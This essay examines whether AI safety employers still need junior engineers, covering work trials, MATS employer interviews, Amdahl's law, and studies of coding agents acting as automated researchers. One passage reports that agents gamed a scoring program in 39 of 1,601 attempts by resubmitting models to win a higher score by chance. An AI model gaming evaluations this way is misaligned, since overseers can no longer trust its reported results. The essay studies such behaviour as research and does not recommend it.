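This comparison covers only where the referee worked, not what they wrote. The employers meant detailed judgements from people they knew. Some wanted mentors to give each departing fellow a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. These evaluations would help most if employers could also see how the same mentor had rated other fellows, since an 8 means little from someone who gives everyone an 8. They would also help people who may do excellent work but don't know anyone whose opinion an employer trusts.

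### Work trials

A work trial is the only test that can include nearly the whole job. The candidate can write a brief, build something, find that it doesn't work and explain this to a supervisor. FAR.AI's trials last one or two weeks. MATS will give shortlisted applicants for its Residency, a separate programme, either a paid work test or an interview in the first week of December 2026.

Longer trials reveal more. A supervisor can see within a week how fast a junior builds and whether they ask for help early. Good research judgement takes longer to recognise, partly because the supervisor usually supplies the first question. Some employers told MATS that even three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

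Yet some of the employers also suggested four-week trials designed purely for hiring. They expected to assess four to five times as many candidates but get less finished research. Replacing a three-month fellowship with four-week trials creates only three times as many places, so they presumably also planned to spend less time supervising each person.

An employer who tries out more people can judge each one less accurately and still hire someone as good. Suppose an employer watches ten people in a long fellowship, rates them with a validity of 0.7, and hires the top-rated one. On average, that person's rating is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so their later work should be about 1.1 standard deviations better than average. If the employer instead gives 45 people short trials, the top rating averages about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so short trials with a validity of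 only 0.49 would work as well.

These numbers are invented. The comparison assumes that the other 35 candidates are as good as the first ten and that both formats measure the same thing. If the four-week format measures only speed, the employer will choose the fast Junior A over the slower Junior B nearly every time, even if the role needs independence and no matter how many people take part.

A trial could test both speed and independence. For the first two weeks, the candidate might work from a complete brief, such as one for the hint experiment. For the last two, the candidate could write the brief, as in the test suggested for A and B before a promotion. Two weeks is a small sample of independent work, but it's more than most mentors can report on if they wrote all of their fellows' briefs.

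A four-week trial also favours students and people between jobs, because working programmers would have to resign or use up their holiday to take part. Paying candidates helps, but those who resigned would still be out of work if they were rejected. An employer could let candidates do the same work part-time over a longer period, though the supervisor would then have to stay available for longer.

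## Whether engineering still limits the work

Employers need better hiring tests only if they still want juniors to build experiments. When Andy Jones wrote in 2021 that a shortage of great engineers limited Anthropic's safety work, people wrote nearly all of the code by hand. MATS has since asked employers what they lack, in early 2024 and again in late 2025, and coding agents spread between the two rounds.

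### What employers wanted in early 2024

For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (May 2024), yams (a screen name), Carson Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and other specialists on behalf of MATS. They found only partial support for a claim they had often heard, that the field's main shortage was of research leaders. Their ranking uses MATS's names for three types of people: Iterators run experiments fast, Connectors originate agendas, and Amplifiers manage or support research.

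| Kind of employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The company teams had a large backlog of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They hoped experienced Iterators would clear the backlog. Nearly every job there also required very strong software skills, because a weaker programmer could easily get lost in the company's enormous codebase.

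Few employers wanted another Connector. Most small organisations exist to pursue their founder's idea, and one interviewee said that a newcomer's ideas "would have to be really good". In a comment on the post, yams added that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

A backlog like this is better evidence for Andy Jones's claim than his own recruiting post, because it means teams had more questions than people to answer them. But the small organisations ranked Iterators above machine learning engineers, and experienced Iterators design experiments as well as run them. Someone also had to scope the unformulated questions in the companies' backlog before anyone could build anything.

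A reader also pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. If the field lacked good new agendas, most of the people needed to pursue them would belong in organisations that didn't yet exist for MATS to interview.

Someone from Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking for a different reason. They said the team considered managers its most important hires but also valued research engineers more than the post suggested. In their view, the team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, about finding recognisable concepts inside a large model, would have been impossible without engineers solving very hard problems. In reply, yams estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a team can need a manager most urgently while needing far more Iterators in total. In the limiting-factor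 formula, hiring a manager raises the supervision limit, which lets the team take on more Iterators.

The interviews were anonymous, and MATS published a "distilled consensus" without saying how many people held each view, so one or two forceful interviewees from a small category could have decided that category's ranking. MATS also concluded that it should mostly train Iterators, partly because it found them relatively easy to identify, train and place. That may be the right decision, but MATS, as a training programme, has an interest in finding demand for the people it can train.

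### What had changed by late 2025

MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025 and found that the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Even organisations with money to hire found that each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffered, so they looked for people who could work almost alone from the start. A few large organisations had supervisors to spare but couldn't get permission to add staff.

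Technical teams still strongly preferred Iterators, but employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Most technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years. In a comment, the report's author wrote that AI companies already wanted someone closer to a Connector and Iterator combined, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste".

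Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, also called mentorship the field's main bottleneck on the podcast Into AI Safety. Yet he said MATS had turned down about 80% of the 275 people who applied to mentor in a summer programme. He thought at least 100 of those rejected were good enough to mentor, and he had passed their names to other programmes. The two statements are compatible if many researchers can spare an hour a week for a fellow but few can manage a new employee for years. They also suggest that fellowships could grow faster than the number of jobs for the people who finish them.

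The change since 2024 may be smaller than it looks. Growing organisations already put Amplifiers first in the earlier interviews, and both rounds found demand for Iterators. John Teichman alone conducted the later interviews and wrote the report, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations, kept the speakers anonymous and included some governance groups. Here too, MATS has an interest in the findings because it is a training programme. Employers' forecasts deserve particular caution, because the 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs and MATS hasn't formally checked their predictions against what happened.

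### Why cheaper code can make a junior less useful

In the later interviews, employers reported that senior engineers used agents far more effectively than juniors did. MATS calls this the "automation paradox", because weak programmers would seem to gain the most from agents that can write code. Senior engineers recognised badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent wrote and built on it, until the code was so tangled that somebody had to rewrite it all.

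The paradox mostly disappears once we count the senior engineer's time. Suppose a change to the shared code takes eight hours to write by hand. Before agents, a junior wrote it and a senior engineer reviewed it for an hour, saving the senior seven hours. With an agent, the senior can write the instructions and review the result in an hour and a half. If the junior instructs the agent and the senior still reviews for an hour, the junior saves the senior only half an hour. If nobody reviews the changes and the senior later has to spend a day rewriting one in four of them, the senior spends an average of two hours per change, more than the hour and a half it would take without the junior.

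These numbers are invented, but they show that a junior can become less useful without getting worse at the job. The problem is smaller in a quick first test, where the code is used for an afternoon and its design hardly matters. Even the final version of the hint experiment needs correct code more than elegant code. Employers were mainly describing large codebases that many people share for years.

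Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions partly supports them. A model read each transcript, rated how well the user understood the task, and judged whether there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, that the session had succeeded. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

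But Anthropic measured knowledge of the task at hand, which differs from seniority. People in software jobs succeeded in 30% of their sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs, and most of the benefit of expertise came between novice and intermediate. A junior who has read hint transcripts for three weeks might count as an expert on that experiment, while a senior engineer new to the project might not. A session that goes well may also make the user look more knowledgeable, which would bias the expertise ratings. Tangled code can pass all its tests, so the study doesn't measure the problem that worried employers most.

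### How much of the code AI writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It misses some of Claude's work, and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. Juniors on safety projects write a lot of such code, so the higher estimate may better fit their work.

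AI writes a much larger share of the code at Anthropic than it does for most programmers. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an Anthropic spokesperson's estimate that AI writes 70% to 90% of the code across the company. It also reported a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by American programmers on GitHub. The two figures measure different things, and the *Science* data are older than the May figure.

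The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

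Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also cites, shows how much a faster step can speed up the whole job. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose building and running take 60% of a project and agents make both eight times faster. The project then goes 2.1 times faster, and it would go only 2.5 times faster if building and running took no time at all. For a fourfold gain, the tasks that agents speed up must previously have taken at least 75% of people's time, or 86% if agents make those tasks eight times faster. So either Anthropic's researchers used to spend most of their working time on such tasks, or many of them overestimated the gain.

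The remaining steps then take up most of the project. In an extreme case, Redwood's replication of the hint experiment, the write-up took most of the 28 hours once software did the building. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck. The company now also has Claude read every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and prototypes than Anthropic can pursue. Now that code is easier to produce, the company is short of people's time to check it and to choose among the ideas.

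### Agents with a fixed target

The share of code is weak evidence of whether an agent could do a junior's whole job. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on a larger part of the job in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen was an Anthropic fellow, and the study was a fellowship project.

The team chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and a small open-weight model for each. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again.

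The score for each failure combined three to five benchmarks (standard tests) by geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap to perfection on three benchmarks but none on a fourth scored zero. The team also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. On all ten failures, the agents found methods that improved the score, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark they had never seen.

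For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to work out an idea, which the team then implemented. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, in 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts per failure. If the scores contained random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about eight points too high by luck. Anthropic's summary also compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for humans, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' ideas. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was 20% ahead of the best human one, which implies that the best human idea closed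 about 60% to 70% of the gap.

In a second comparison, which tests the value of human ideas more directly, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. But all the agents read the same published research first. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which builds on a technique people had already published. A researcher's idea may therefore matter much more when the literature doesn't already contain a good one.

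The study covers building quickly and getting a method to work, the part of the junior's work that Perez weights most heavily. People still chose the failures, validated the benchmarks and wrote the rules. The agents also needed watching, because they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a team would have good reason to delegate this kind of search even if it paid someone to check for cheating.

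### Agents with an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents much less specific goals, using research questions from two unpublished papers. One paper studied the personas that language models adopt, and the other looked for ways to detect when the tables given to a model no longer resemble those it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, rented processors and web access. One of the original paper's authors then graded the result like a conference submission.

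The agents solved every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them, including rented machines that kept crashing. Before seeing any results, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The human authors also found the agents' early hypotheses similar to their own. Even so, one author gave the agent's paper two points out of six and the other gave it one.

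The agents went wrong after their first tests gave disappointing results. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but committed to one method after five. The other agent tried and dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining time documenting a negative result. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, though that agent found more realistic data.

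Two papers is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. The team acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. It released the reviews and most of the agents' work so that others can disagree.

For juniors, a more important limit of the study is that the agents had no supervisor. They had to design tests, interpret failures and decide when to start again, all of which a junior on a senior-directed project can discuss with a supervisor every week. Someone like Africa could probably have told the agent after the first day that its test was too small to rule anything out. The study therefore shows that agents can't yet replace the junior and the supervisor together. An employer would learn more by giving one supervisor an agent and another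 supervisor a junior with an agent, then comparing the results and the hours each supervisor spent.

Anthropic tested a smaller part of this judgement, choosing the next step, in *When AI builds itself*. The test used 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn. Other Claude models were given only what had happened before that point and suggested what to do next. A judge model that was shown how the session ended rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, the April model's suggestions would be rated better about 42% of the time overall. They are already useful as a second opinion, but the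 researcher would still need to know when to ignore them.

Chen's and Kirgis's teams probably got different results in large part because their targets differed. An agent that can score its own attempts can recover from a bad idea by trying 100 others. Without a trusted score, it has to judge for itself whether an experiment settled anything. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research lacks such a score. They worry that systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents notice could leave developers confident in an unsafe model, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Checking becomes more valuable as agents produce more, and a junior who only reruns the agent's code won't catch a mistake in what the code measures.

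### Who is still hiring juniors

Fellowships have grown throughout this period. Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows in its first cohort and has now had more than 200. It is accepting applications for January until 18 October. MATS began with a pilot of five people and is also recruiting for its winter programme. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute have all advertised for research engineers in 2026.

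Fellowships cost money and take up mentors' time, and more than a third of Anthropic's past fellows went on to join the company. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already made juniors unnecessary.

However, an employer can want fellows even if it has enough engineers. A fellowship lets it watch someone work for months before making a job offer. Fellowships may also produce the supervisors the field lacks. Kidd says MATS tries to choose the people it can most quickly prepare to lead research, even if others would gain more from the programme. For fellows chosen this way, running experiments is partly training to supervise others.

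The work itself is changing too. The AI Security Institute wants its engineers and scientists to be able to supervise agents. A team could therefore hire as many juniors as before but ask them to write almost no code by hand, and the number of vacancies wouldn't show the change.

### Three readings of the 2021 claim

Anthropic comes closest to the view that the claim was right but no longer holds. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that coding and running experiments now take almost no human time, and that people's remaining advantage, "for now", is in research taste and judgement. Andy Jones gave feedback on the piece, which doesn't discuss his earlier argument. The experiments on agents support this view for building well-defined projects. But review is still a bottleneck at Anthropic, and reviewing code is engineering work. The employers MATS interviewed expected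 junior execution to lose value over the next two to five years, so in late 2025 they didn't think this had fully happened.

The same interviews give some support to the view that the claim holds only for experienced engineers, although the shortage employers reported was of supervisors. Employers said that senior engineers used agents far better. AI companies also needed senior software skills outside research, to put safety measures into their main products. That work means reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, accuracy or following instructions, a skill people usually learn over years in industry. Companies tended to fill such jobs from their own engineering staff. The view is close to what Jones wrote in 2021, since he wanted great software engineers and treated research experience as optional. On this reading, the mistake was applying his claim to people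 still learning to program.

The shortage may always have been of people who can both build and choose, though this is more of an inference. Jones argued that whoever has an idea for a large model needs to be an engineer or work with one. In 2021, Redwood expected to struggle to find people who could lead, execute and also reason about alignment. Small organisations in 2024 preferred Iterators to machine learning engineers, and by late 2025 the companies wanted Iterators with exceptional taste. The rejected papers are also examples of capable builders choosing badly.

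"Always" is probably too strong. When a well-chosen experiment took weeks to code, someone who could only build saved the supervisor those weeks. FAR.AI set out to supply researchers with engineers for this reason, and the companies' backlog in 2024 suggests that many more would have been welcome. Agents have removed much of that saving, so the ability to choose experiments well, once a useful addition, has become the main reason to hire a person. A combination of the first and third readings fits the evidence better than either alone, and experienced engineers are still needed for large shared codebases.

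This is awkward for juniors, who are new to choosing research questions. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators develop taste by running many experiments and discussing them with others in the field. A junior who lets an agent both choose and run the next experiment gets little of that practice. A junior who predicts each result, decides what to run next and reads the transcripts could get much more of it in a week than a junior in 2021, who might have spent that week fixing the code that sent the prompts.
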